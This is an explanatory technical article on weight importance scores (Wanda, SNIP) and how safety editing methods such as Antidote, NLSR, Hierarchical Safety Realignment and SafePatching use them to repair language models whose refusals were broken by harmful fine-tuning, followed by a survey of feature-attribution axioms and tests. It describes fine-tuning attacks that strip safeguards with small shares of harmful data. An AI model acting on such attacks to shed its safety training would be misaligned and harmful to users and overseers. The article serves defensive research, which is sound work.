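# Which properties should importance scores for safety editing satisfy?

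## What are importance scores, and how are they used to repair a model?

An importance score is a number that estimates how much a weight, or a group of weights, in a neural network matters for some behaviour. Engineers first used these scores to shrink models by deleting the lowest-scoring weights. Safety researchers now also use them to repair language models that give harmful answers. They compute the scores on harmful or safety-related text, then delete, protect or restore the highest-scoring weights. Safety editing means changing selected weights of a trained model, in this way or a similar one, to make its behaviour safer or keep it safe. A score that works well for shrinking models may work badly for repairing them, so evidence that it works for one purpose does not show that it works for the other.

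### The parts of a model

A language model reads a text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It does this mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ is a table of numbers, set during training, with one row for each output of a layer and one column for each input. The layer's inputs $x_j$, called input activations, vary with the text being processed, unlike the weights. Output $i$ of the layer is the sum of $W_{ij}x_j$ over all inputs $j$, so each weight determines how strongly one input affects one output.

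The loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For a prompt and its response, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the response. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training consists largely of computing gradients and moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

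Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task or a style of answering. Developers often leave the original matrix $W$ unchanged and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which consists of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ they add to $W$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 256 holds one-eighth as many numbers as the matrix.

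Developers also fine-tune models to respond to harmful requests with a refusal, but this training is easy to undo. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which harmful instructions making up 1% of an otherwise clean dataset were enough to break a model's safeguards. In much safety editing, the provider starts with a customised model that now answers harmful requests and wants to repair it without training it all over again.

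### Three formulas

The simplest score is the magnitude of the weight,

$$|W_{ij}|,$$

which needs no data at all. Its weakness is that a small weight may sit on a very large input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiplied the magnitude by the size of the input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 .$$

Here $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input $j$ over every token in a calibration set, the texts on which one runs the model to compute the scores. Sun and colleagues called the method Wanda, for "weights and activations". Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has norm 100, while another weight in the same row is 2 and its input has norm 1. Ranking by magnitude puts the second weight above the first. The Wanda scores are 50 and 2, which reverses the order, because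 deleting the first weight would change the layer's output far more. Computing the scores requires text but no labels or gradients. They ran the model forward once over 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages.

SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr introduced in 2018, brings in the loss. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, give the form that safety researchers use for language models:

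$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right| .$$

Each $x$ is a prompt with a response, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on the response, and the average is over the calibration set $D$. The product inside the absolute value estimates, to first order, how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Unlike Wanda, SNIP requires a response for every prompt and a backward pass through the model as well as a forward pass. Because SNIP takes the absolute value, a weight whose deletion would make a harmful response less likely can score as high as one whose deletion would make it more likely. A signed score omits the absolute value and so distinguishes the two cases.

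Wanda and SNIP were both developed for compression, to find weights that a model can do without. With Wanda, Sun and colleagues rank the weights within each row of a matrix and delete a fixed share from the bottom. When they removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, mean accuracy on seven standard tasks fell from 59.99% to 54.21%. When they scored the weights by magnitude instead, it fell to 46.94%. In the 65-billion-parameter version, removing half the weights with Wanda lowered accuracy only from 66.97% to 66.67%. The lower half of a Wanda ranking is therefore largely dispensable, at least in large models.

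### Deleting, protecting and restoring

Safety editing uses importance scores in three ways. One is to delete weights thought to cause harm. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) computes Wanda scores on harmful questions with harmful answers and sets the highest-scored weights to zero. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues) looks for unsafe parameters in the changes fine-tuning made to the model, removes them, and recalibrates what remains. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deletes weights by a signed SNIP score but spares those that also rank high on ordinary data.

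Importance scores are also used to protect weights credited with safety. Usually, one scores the weights on examples of safe behaviour and freezes the highest-scoring ones while a customer fine-tunes the rest. Yi and colleagues report, citing 2024 work by Boyi Wei and others, that freezing alone does not stop a fine-tuning attack. Wanda scoring on safety data is still used to locate such weights, however. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to identify "safety neurons", which score high on malicious prompts but not on benign ones, to test how well a model withstands their loss.

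The remaining use is to restore weights that fine-tuning or pruning has damaged. NLSR, short for neuron-level safety realignment, is an example for fine-tuning. (The "neurons" in its name, as in much of this literature, are single entries of a matrix.) Yi and colleagues first build a reference model safer than the one they started from. They take the adapter $W_0$ from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the adapter $W_a$ from later training on human preferences, and extrapolate past the second:

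$$W_e = (1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0, \qquad \beta = 0.9 .$$

They then score the entries of the reference adapter with their own method, which finds a low-rank approximation to each layer's outputs on safety data and keeps the entries that come out largest, by default the top 20%. After the customer's fine-tuning, they compare the new values of these entries with the reference values, layer by layer. They then copy the reference values into randomly drawn layers, using a draw meant to favour the layers that have drifted furthest.

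The most important experiment for judging scores changes only the rule for selecting entries. Llama3-8B, aligned and then fine-tuned on a sentiment task with 5% harmful data, gave harmful answers to 56.6% of test questions. Restoring entries chosen by Yi and colleagues' own score reduced this to 20.4%, compared with 30.1% for SNIP, 31.4% for Wanda and 46.1% for random choice. Random choice therefore achieved a reduction of 10.5 points, about two fifths of Wanda's 25.2. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety-related entries that the random draw happens to include. A simpler possible explanation is that the transplanted values come from a model safer than the aligned original, so copying any large share of them will move the damaged model towards it. Under either explanation, the rankings did better than chance here, and comparing them with the random result shows by how much.

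The three scores also selected many of the same entries. When each method selected its top 30%, the overlap between methods stayed above 0.6 across the damaged layers, compared with about 0.3 expected for two random selections of that size. This agreement is weaker evidence than Yi and colleagues take it to be, because scores that all depend on the size of the weights will agree to some extent regardless of what the weights do.

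Hierarchical Safety Realignment repairs safety damage caused by pruning. Li and colleagues used Wanda to delete half the weights in six models that handle both images and text. Attack success rates rose on all six, by roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. Their explanation is that weights which matter for refusals matter little for ordinary tasks, so a ranking computed on ordinary data places them near the bottom. To repair the model, they first turn off each attention head in turn (attention heads are the units that carry information between positions in a text) and measure how much the model's behaviour on malicious prompts changes. In the few heads with the largest effect, they restore deleted weights that score high on examples of refusal and scored just below the cutoff on ordinary data.

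On one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL, the average attack success rate was 1.88% before pruning, 14.47% after pruning with Wanda and 11.02% after the repair. This recovered 27% of the lost safety by restoring about two in every million deleted weights. On models built on Llama 3, the method recovered only 15 to 17%. Li and colleagues also tried restoring every deleted weight in the chosen heads, about 650 times as many for Qwen2.5-VL. The result was slightly worse, 9.40% against 9.00% on one benchmark, a difference of two answers across 500 prompts. They infer that some of those weights reduce safety.

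SafePatching doesn't fit neatly into any of the three uses, because the score decides what to add. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, train two altered copies of a model. One is trained to produce less harmful text and the other to refuse less readily, since aligned models also refuse harmless questions that happen to contain an alarming word. The difference between each copy and the original is a "patch". They rank the entries within each patch by SNIP score and give priority to those that rank high in the safety patch but not in the other. They fill the rest of each patch with randomly chosen entries, then add both patches to the original model. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the average success rate of four attacks, on harmful requests absent from the training data, fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, and refusals of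 harmless questions on the XSTest benchmark fell from 8.0% to 3.3%. It is uncommon for both to improve. But because each patch includes random entries, we can't tell from these results how much the scores contributed.

### Reading the ranking from the other end

All of these methods act on the top or upper part of the ranking, whereas compression removes the lowest-scored weights. This difference is easy to overlook because the formula is the same. Compression only requires that low-scored weights be dispensable. If a useless weight gets a high score by mistake, the compressed model keeps an unnecessary weight, and nobody notices. When an editor deletes the highest-scored weights, the same mistake removes a weight unrelated to harm and leaves a related one in place.

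The compression results of Sun and colleagues show that one can remove the lower half of the ranking with little loss of performance. They don't test the order within the upper half, or whether the top few per cent on harmful text have anything to do with harm. They may not, because the Wanda score multiplies by the size of the input, and large language models have a small number of input features about 100 times larger than the rest. Weights attached to those features will tend to crowd the top of the ranking on almost any text, harmful or not. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's predictions degrade badly once these features are zeroed.

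### Antidote step by step

Antidote is the clearest case of deletion by Wanda score. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues align Llama2-7B by fine-tuning it on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. To simulate a customer, they then fine-tune the aligned model on 5,000 more examples. Most come from SST2, a task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the rest are harmful questions with harmful answers. Next they run the resulting model on 2,000 other harmful question-answer pairs and compute a Wanda score for each weight, averaging the input norm over the pairs. Finally, they set the fraction $\alpha$ of weights with the highest scores to zero, with no further training. The last two steps add about two and a half minutes to a process that takes an hour and three quarters.

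To measure harm they put 1,000 unseen harmful instructions to the model and let a separate moderation model flag the unsafe answers; the harmful score is the percentage flagged. The results for Llama2-7B, with ordinary fine-tuning as the undefended case, were these:

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Antidote | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Antidote |
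|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.30 | 52.90 | 95.87 | 93.58 |
| 5% | 76.70 | 61.20 | 95.18 | 93.46 |
| 10% | 79.00 | 61.20 | 95.07 | 93.12 |
| 20% | 79.40 | 64.60 | 95.18 | 93.35 |
| 50% | 80.20 | 64.50 | 93.69 | 91.74 |
| Average | 73.52 | 60.88 | 95.00 | 93.05 |

On average, the harmful score falls by 12.6 points and accuracy by about 2. The benefit holds up as the share of harmful data grows, which was the aim, whereas the rival defences tested tended to weaken. But the repaired model still answers three in five harmful questions unsafely. After clean fine-tuning, Antidote brings no gain, with a harmful score of 52.90 against 52.30 without it. A model that answers half of all harmful questions unsafely presumably has weights that help it do so, yet deleting the top-scored weights did not make it safer. The method therefore reverses some of the damage done by harmful fine-tuning. That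 is useful to a provider, but it is less than one would expect when Antidote describes the deleted weights as "responsible for the generation of harmful content".

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task and on how much one deletes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the harmful score fell from 77.8 to 65.3, while accuracy fell by about a quarter, from 21.9% to 16.1%. On SST2, raising $\alpha$ to 0.25 lowered the harmful score to 57.0 and accuracy to 80.05%. It is unclear which setting produced the main results. The paper gives 0.2 as the default for $\alpha$, but its comparison of settings lists the main figures, 64.60 and 93.35, under 0.1.

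A more serious gap is that the paper does not make clear which weights the mask covers. Huang and colleagues write of scoring each parameter in the model, and their formula applies to the weights after fine-tuning. But they used separate low-rank adapters for alignment and fine-tuning, and they do not say whether they merged these into the main matrices before scoring. If the mask covers whole matrices, Antidote deletes things the model learned in its original training, but if it covers only adapters, Antidote deletes part of what alignment and fine-tuning added. The modest loss of accuracy suggests, but does not establish, that the mask covers only adapters, because zeroing the top tenth of the full matrices by Wanda score ought to hit the very large features that the model depends on.

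If the mask does cover the fine-tuning adapter, the choice of weights might matter little. Suppose the mask zeroes a random tenth of the entries in $B$ and, independently, a random tenth in $A$, without using any score. On average the product $BA$ shrinks to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of its former size, so the model moves about a fifth of the way back to where it stood before the customer's fine-tuning. Antidote reports that its method brings the model's internal activations closer to those of the aligned model and takes this as a sign that it found the harmful parameters, but a mask that merely shrank the adapter could have much the same effect.

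Huang and colleagues ran two relevant comparisons. In the first, they computed the Wanda scores on benign data from the customer's task instead of harmful pairs. Averaged over four levels of contamination, the harmful score was 67.35 with the mask from harmful data and 68.48 with the mask from benign data. The table has no undefended row, but in the main experiment, whose settings evidently differ a little, the same four levels average 78.8 without defence. If that figure roughly carries over, the benign-data mask reduces the score about nine tenths as much as the harmful-data mask. The authors conclude that harmful data are necessary, but their numbers fit better with the view that harmful data help slightly and that most of the effect comes from deleting high-scored weights of any kind.

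The second comparison varies the number of harmful examples used for scoring. With no examples, the Wanda score reduces to plain magnitude, and the harmful score was 72.1. It fell to 70.6 with five examples, 69.3 with a thousand, and 69.4 with five thousand. Using activations as well as magnitude therefore lowered the harmful score by just under three points, and the first five examples account for more than half of that drop.

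The 2024 preprint does not test a random mask of the same size, the comparison that would decide the matter. A later result makes this omission harder to excuse. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with *Antidote*, found that adding purely random perturbations to a model after harmful fine-tuning also reduces its harmful behaviour, though it somewhat worsens performance on the task. A fine-tuned model can therefore become less harmful without anyone identifying a harmful weight, so a fall in the harmful score is weak evidence that a ranking found one. The finding does not show that a random mask would match Antidote, because adding noise to weights differs from zeroing them.

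## What has feature attribution asked of its scores?

Feature attribution gives each input of a model, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to one output. Researchers used it to explain the decisions of image and text classifiers before anyone repaired language models by scoring weights, and they too had no list of correct scores to check against. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs. Methods distribute it very differently. The paper cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

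Looking at the scores does not settle which method is right. Suppose the scores for a photograph of a butterfly highlight the leaf it sits on. The method may be wrong, or the model may really use the leaf. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not think of an experiment that separated these two possibilities from a third, that altering the image to test the scores had introduced artefacts. They therefore turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have whatever the model.

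### The axioms

Let $F$ be the function the model computes, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ the input, and $x'$ a baseline input that represents having nothing to explain. For images, the baseline is usually all black. An attribution method gives each component $x_i$ a score $A_i$.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in input $i$, and $F(x)\neq F(x')$, then $A_i\neq 0$ |
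| Dummy, or sensitivity (b) | If $F$ does not depend on $x_i$ at all, then $A_i=0$ |
| Implementation invariance | If $F(z)=G(z)$ for every input $z$, then $A(F)=A(G)$ |
| Completeness | $\sum_i A_i=F(x)-F(x')$ |
| Linearity | $A(aF+bG)=a\,A(F)+b\,A(G)$ |
| Symmetry | If swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$, and $x_i=x_j$ and $x'_i=x'_j$, then $A_i=A_j$ |

Completeness implies sensitivity (a), because when only one input differs from the baseline, its score has to account for the whole change in output. Implementation invariance rules out several popular methods. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, pass finite differences back through the network one layer at a time. The chain rule holds for gradients but not, in general, for finite differences, so two networks with identical outputs can receive different scores. (For weights the axiom needs restating,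 since the weights are themselves part of the implementation.)

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to each input is an obvious candidate for a score, and it fails sensitivity (a). Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, the common unit that replaces negative numbers by zero:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The function's output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output increases by 1. But the output has saturated by $x=2$, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't reflect this increase. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero.

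Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. In practice, one approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

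Both scores are correct, though. The gradient shows that small changes around 2 don't affect the output, and integrated gradients shows that moving from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Which score to use depends on whether the edit will change the input slightly or remove it.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Under the formula, an input equal to its baseline value scores zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore gets no credit, even if the model relies on the pixel being black.

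### How much the axioms settle

A method can satisfy most of the axioms and still be useless. One such method splits the difference $F(x)-F(x')$ equally among all the inputs on which $F$ depends. It satisfies completeness, both sensitivity axioms, implementation invariance and symmetry, and violates only linearity. But for $F=100x_1+x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, it gives each input 50.5, whereas integrated gradients gives 100 and 1. Satisfying an axiom rules out one particular defect for every model to which the theorem applies, but it guarantees nothing about the order of the scores unless the axiom concerns order.

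Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms together leave integrated gradients as almost the only choice. A path method integrates the gradient along a path from baseline to input, which need not be straight. They took from the economics of cost sharing a theorem that only path methods satisfy the dummy axiom, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance, and added a proof that only the straight path preserves symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to both steps and repair the argument by adding axioms. One of these, non-decreasing positivity, requires that no score be negative if moving inputs from the baseline towards their final values never lowers the output. Together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, it allows only averages over paths on which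 every input moves only towards its final value. Among methods that use a single path of this kind, only integrated gradients both preserves symmetry and is unaffected by the units in which inputs are measured.

Averages over several paths remain possible, including a well-known rival, the Shapley value, on which the popular method SHAP is based. It switches inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones, in every possible order, and averages the change from each switch. For $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". The uniqueness results are sound once repaired, but they don't settle which method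 to use, because that still depends on which axioms one accepts.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that completeness and sensitivity, by which they mean the dummy axiom, are too restrictive. They prove that, for a smooth model, any method satisfying these two axioms and linearity has the form

$$A(x,F)=\nabla F(x_0)\odot(x-x')+A(x,R),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $x_0$ is any point one likes, and $R$ is the part of $F$ that a linear approximation at $x_0$ misses. If the scores also vary continuously enough with the model, the last term is no larger than $\tfrac12 L\,d\,M$. Here $d$ is the number of inputs, $M$ the model's greatest curvature, and $L$ a measure of how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau infer that all such methods resemble gradient times input and may share its faults.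 For nearly linear models that follows. For sharply curved ones the bound is too loose to force any resemblance, as the saturated example shows: gradient times input gives 0 there and integrated gradients gives 1, and rounding off the corner to make the function smooth would change little.

Completeness has a more serious cost, which is easiest to see with a single input. Completeness then fixes the score at $f(x)-f(x')$ and leaves no room for anything else. A function that has risen by 1 since the baseline may be rising, falling or flat at $x$, and its score is 1 in all three cases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, extend this to many inputs. They consider a user who wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to one feature near $x$, for example that it increases or that it decreases, and who sees only the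 scores. For any method that is complete and linear, and any way of deciding from its scores,

$$\text{true-negative rate}\;\le\;1-\text{true-positive rate},$$

where each rate is the worst case over all models that fit the description. Tossing a coin does equally well. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near $x$ as desired and then bends the function elsewhere, between $x$ and the baseline, until the score takes whatever value one chooses.

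The theorem requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models rich enough to allow this bending, such as ReLU networks of moderate size. It does not apply to linear models, which most methods explain correctly. It also describes the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets of tables and images. On each, they trained ten networks from different random seeds, varied one feature at a time, and checked whether the scores predicted which way the output would change and whether it would change strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both. On simple tables the plain gradient could do better, and in theory it is perfectly accurate when the changes are small enough. On images no method did much better than chance.

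Rankings have another limit when features are collinear. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the proof was checked with the proof assistant Lean. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking orders every feature, not that the scores sum to anything. Suppose two features carry the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the second, so a ranking faithful to each model changes from run to run. Averaging the scores over many trained models restores stability, but the resulting ranking no longer orders the duplicates.

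Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then answering it by measurement, running the model many times on altered inputs. This takes more computation than calculating a score, but the theorem does not limit it.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test applies the same idea to a ranking. It removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how fast the output falls, or removes the lowest-scoring inputs and measures how long the output stays high. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) calls these the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first evaluations. Sun and colleagues deleted the bottom half of the Wanda ranking in their compression experiments, which amounts to a least-relevant-first test on weights. Antidote deletes the most relevant weights first.

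A network needs a value in every input position, so removing an input means replacing its value. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) distinguishes three common ways to do this: inserting a fixed baseline value, averaging over values drawn from the data at large, and averaging over values that are plausible given the remaining inputs. The last is the hardest to estimate. The other two can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with black squares in it, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may then fall simply because the network was not trained on such pictures.

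In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counts pixels of certain colours, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. They also gave it extra channels that disturb the output whenever a colour outside the design appears. Blanking out a pixel with such a colour therefore changes the output even if the pixel was irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual perturbation tests are unreliable on unseen data. Their own test compares a method's scores with the known answer. They note that a method that fails is unfaithful on at least one model, but that passing does not rule out failure on others.

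Lin and colleagues describe a related weakness, which is that two models can agree on every realistic input but receive different scores because they differ on the unrealistic inputs that deletion creates. Others have used this to build models whose reliance on a sensitive feature doesn't show up in SHAP scores. Replacing removed features with plausible values fixes this.

The best-known reply to the distribution-shift objection is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and others introduced in 2018. ROAR deletes the highest-scored inputs from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with gaps like these, a fall in accuracy can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. Sixt and colleagues note that integrated gradients and another method, guided backpropagation, both did worse on this test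 than random scores. However, if two inputs carry the same information and the original model used only one of them, the retrained model can learn to use the other, and accuracy will stay high even though the ranking was correct. ROAR therefore measures how much information the deleted inputs held that the rest did not, which may differ from what the original model used. It also takes a lot of compute, since every point on the curve needs a new model.

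### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Deletion tests can support three claims about a set of inputs or weights. The set is *necessary* for a behaviour if deleting it makes the behaviour disappear. It is *sufficient* if deleting everything else preserves the behaviour. It is *specific* if deleting it leaves other behaviours roughly unchanged.

Small examples show how much necessity and sufficiency can differ. Let two inputs both be 1, with a baseline of 0. If the output is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, deleting either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient alone. If the output is $\max(x_1,x_2)$, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Deleting one input at a time would then suggest that neither matters, although deleting both takes the output to 0.

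Most-relevant-first deletion tests whether the top of a ranking is necessary, and least-relevant-first deletion tests whether what remains is sufficient. Neither tests specificity, for which one has to measure some other behaviour as well. In safety editing this is a large omission, because a model that can no longer produce coherent text gives fewer harmful answers too. (Bilodeau and colleagues also use the word "specificity", but for the true-negative rate of a statistical test.)

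### Randomising the model

The remaining family of tests changes the model rather than the inputs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) start by observing that an edge detector, which doesn't depend on any network, produces images much like the pixel-score maps of some attribution methods. If a method gives the same scores for a trained network and a random one, it cannot be explaining what the trained network learned.

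They ran two checks. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the scores after each step with the original ones. They also randomised single layers on their own. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its scores with those from a network trained on the true labels. The plain gradient passed because it changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU. Its scores barely changed as the layers were randomised, and after training on false labels it still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

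Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. As the upper layers became random, the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible, and the rank correlation between the old and new absolute scores stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues explain this by the form of the score: where one factor is the input itself, the input's structure shows through even if the other factor is noise. (Wanda, too, has the size of the input as a factor.)

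Researchers already disagreed about how to treat signs. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018), which tracked the sum of the integrated gradients scores as the layers became random. Integrated gradients passes the check when its scores keep their signs, so a score that discards signs can fail even when its signed version would pass.

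Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. After they fixed it, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer, so the method still fails, though less completely than first reported. They also showed that most variants of LRP and several related methods fail in the same way, because they pass scores backwards through a chain of matrices that, in the clearest cases, contain no negative numbers. Each multiplication narrows the cone of possible results until almost any starting point leads to the same direction, so the layers nearest the output can change little except the scale of the scores.

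This suggests a simpler check that needs no random weights, which is to compute the scores for a different output and see whether they change. If an explanation of "Persian cat" would serve equally well for "King Charles spaniel", it does not explain either output. Sixt and colleagues compared the scores for an image's correct class with those for a class chosen at random. For the failing methods, the two maps were nearly identical, with a similarity very close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8.

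In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute part of the original result to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network and a trained one may both be right to respond to it. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond differently. In one, each image contained an object that determined the label and another that did not. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, and its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model but doubt that this requirement is strong enough to separate good methods from bad.

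Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, found that the randomisation check and deletion tests rank methods differently. When they replaced the highest-scored patches of an image with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants identified influential regions better than the gradient or integrated gradients did, although guided backpropagation does worse than both on the randomisation check. They give two reasons. First, the check favours noisy scores, because pure noise shows no similarity before and after randomisation, and gradients in deep networks are noisy. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below unchanged, so large activations continue to dominate the output, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. They prove that if one group of activations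 is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, the group with smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted unit. They therefore recommend the check only as a pass-or-fail test of whether randomisation affects the scores at all, since a bigger change does not indicate a better method among those that pass.

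## What does magnitude times activation measure?

A weight's Wanda score exactly equals the size of the change in its layer's output when only that weight is deleted. The formula does not include how that change affects the rest of the model.

### The change in a layer's own output

Let $X_j$ be the list of values that input $j$ takes over all the tokens of the calibration set. Over the same tokens, output $i$ of the layer is the list $O_i=\sum_j W_{ij}X_j$. Now set one weight $W_{ij}$ to zero and leave everything else alone. Output $i$ changes by $-W_{ij}X_j$, no other output changes, and the length of the change is

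$$\lVert -W_{ij}X_j\rVert_2=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2=S_{ij}.$$

*QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) gives this derivation in squared form, which ranks the weights in the same order. The derivation is exact, and any bias term in the layer cancels.

It holds for one weight at a time, however. If one deletes a set $D$ of weights from row $i$, the squared length of the change is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{j\in D}W_{ij}X_j\Big\rVert_2^2=\sum_{j\in D}S_{ij}^2+\sum_{\substack{j,k\in D\\ j\neq k}}W_{ij}W_{ik}\,(X_j\cdot X_k).$$

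By the triangle inequality, deleting a set of weights changes the output by at most the sum of their scores. Deleting weights whose scores have a small sum can therefore change the output only a little. High scores, however, don't guarantee a large change. If two inputs are always equal and their weights are 1 and −1, both weights may have high scores, but deleting the pair changes nothing because their contributions already cancel. Sun and colleagues derive the same formula from SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method that accounts for correlations between inputs. They show that ignoring those correlations reduces SparseGPT's score to the square of their own.

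The score also depends on what replaces the deleted term. *STADE* (2025) shows that Wanda picks the best weight to delete in a layer that has no bias and whose inputs average zero. It also covers layers with a bias, where adjusting the bias can make up for the deleted term's average. The remaining error is $|W_{ij}|$ times the standard deviation of the input. An input that always equals 5 has a large norm and a standard deviation of zero, so Wanda ranks its weight high although a constant could replace the term.

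### From the layer to the loss

Safety editing aims to change what the model finally writes, so the effect on the loss matters more than the effect on one layer. Let $g_{it}$ be the rate at which the loss changes as output $i$ changes at token $t$, counting everything that happens in later layers, and let $g_i$ be the list of these rates over all tokens. Deleting the weight moves output $i$ at token $t$ by $-W_{ij}x_{jt}$. To first order, the loss therefore changes by

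$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx-W_{ij}\sum_t x_{jt}\,g_{it}=-W_{ij}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} .$$

Apart from the minus sign, this is the signed score, and for a single text its absolute value is the SNIP score. It contains the weight and the input, as Wanda does, and also the downstream gradient $g_i$, which Wanda does not.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality relates the two. It states that when one multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, the total is never larger in size than the product of the lists' lengths. Hence

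$$\Big|W_{ij}\sum_t x_{jt}\,g_{it}\Big|\;\le\;|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2\cdot\lVert g_i\rVert_2=S_{ij}\,\lVert g_i\rVert_2 .$$

The Wanda score times the norm of the downstream gradient is thus an upper bound on the first-order effect. It also bounds the exact effect if $\lVert g_i\rVert_2$ is replaced by the largest value it reaches as the weight shrinks to zero. All the weights in one row feed the same output and share the same $g_i$, so ranking them by Wanda score ranks their upper bounds. A low score supports deleting a weight, because its effect must be small compared with the effects others in its row could have, but a high score shows only that the weight's effect could be large.

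Most weights probably have effects far below their ceilings. A weight reaches its ceiling only if its input and gradient are proportional across tokens. For two unrelated lists of 10,000 numbers centred on zero, the sum of products is typically about a hundredth of the maximum. The score can therefore also misrank weights within a row. Suppose a text has two tokens, with downstream gradients of 1 and −1. A weight of 1 with an input of 1 at both tokens scores 1.41 but has a first-order effect of zero. Another weight of 1 in the same row, with inputs of 1 and 0, scores only 1 but has an effect of 1.

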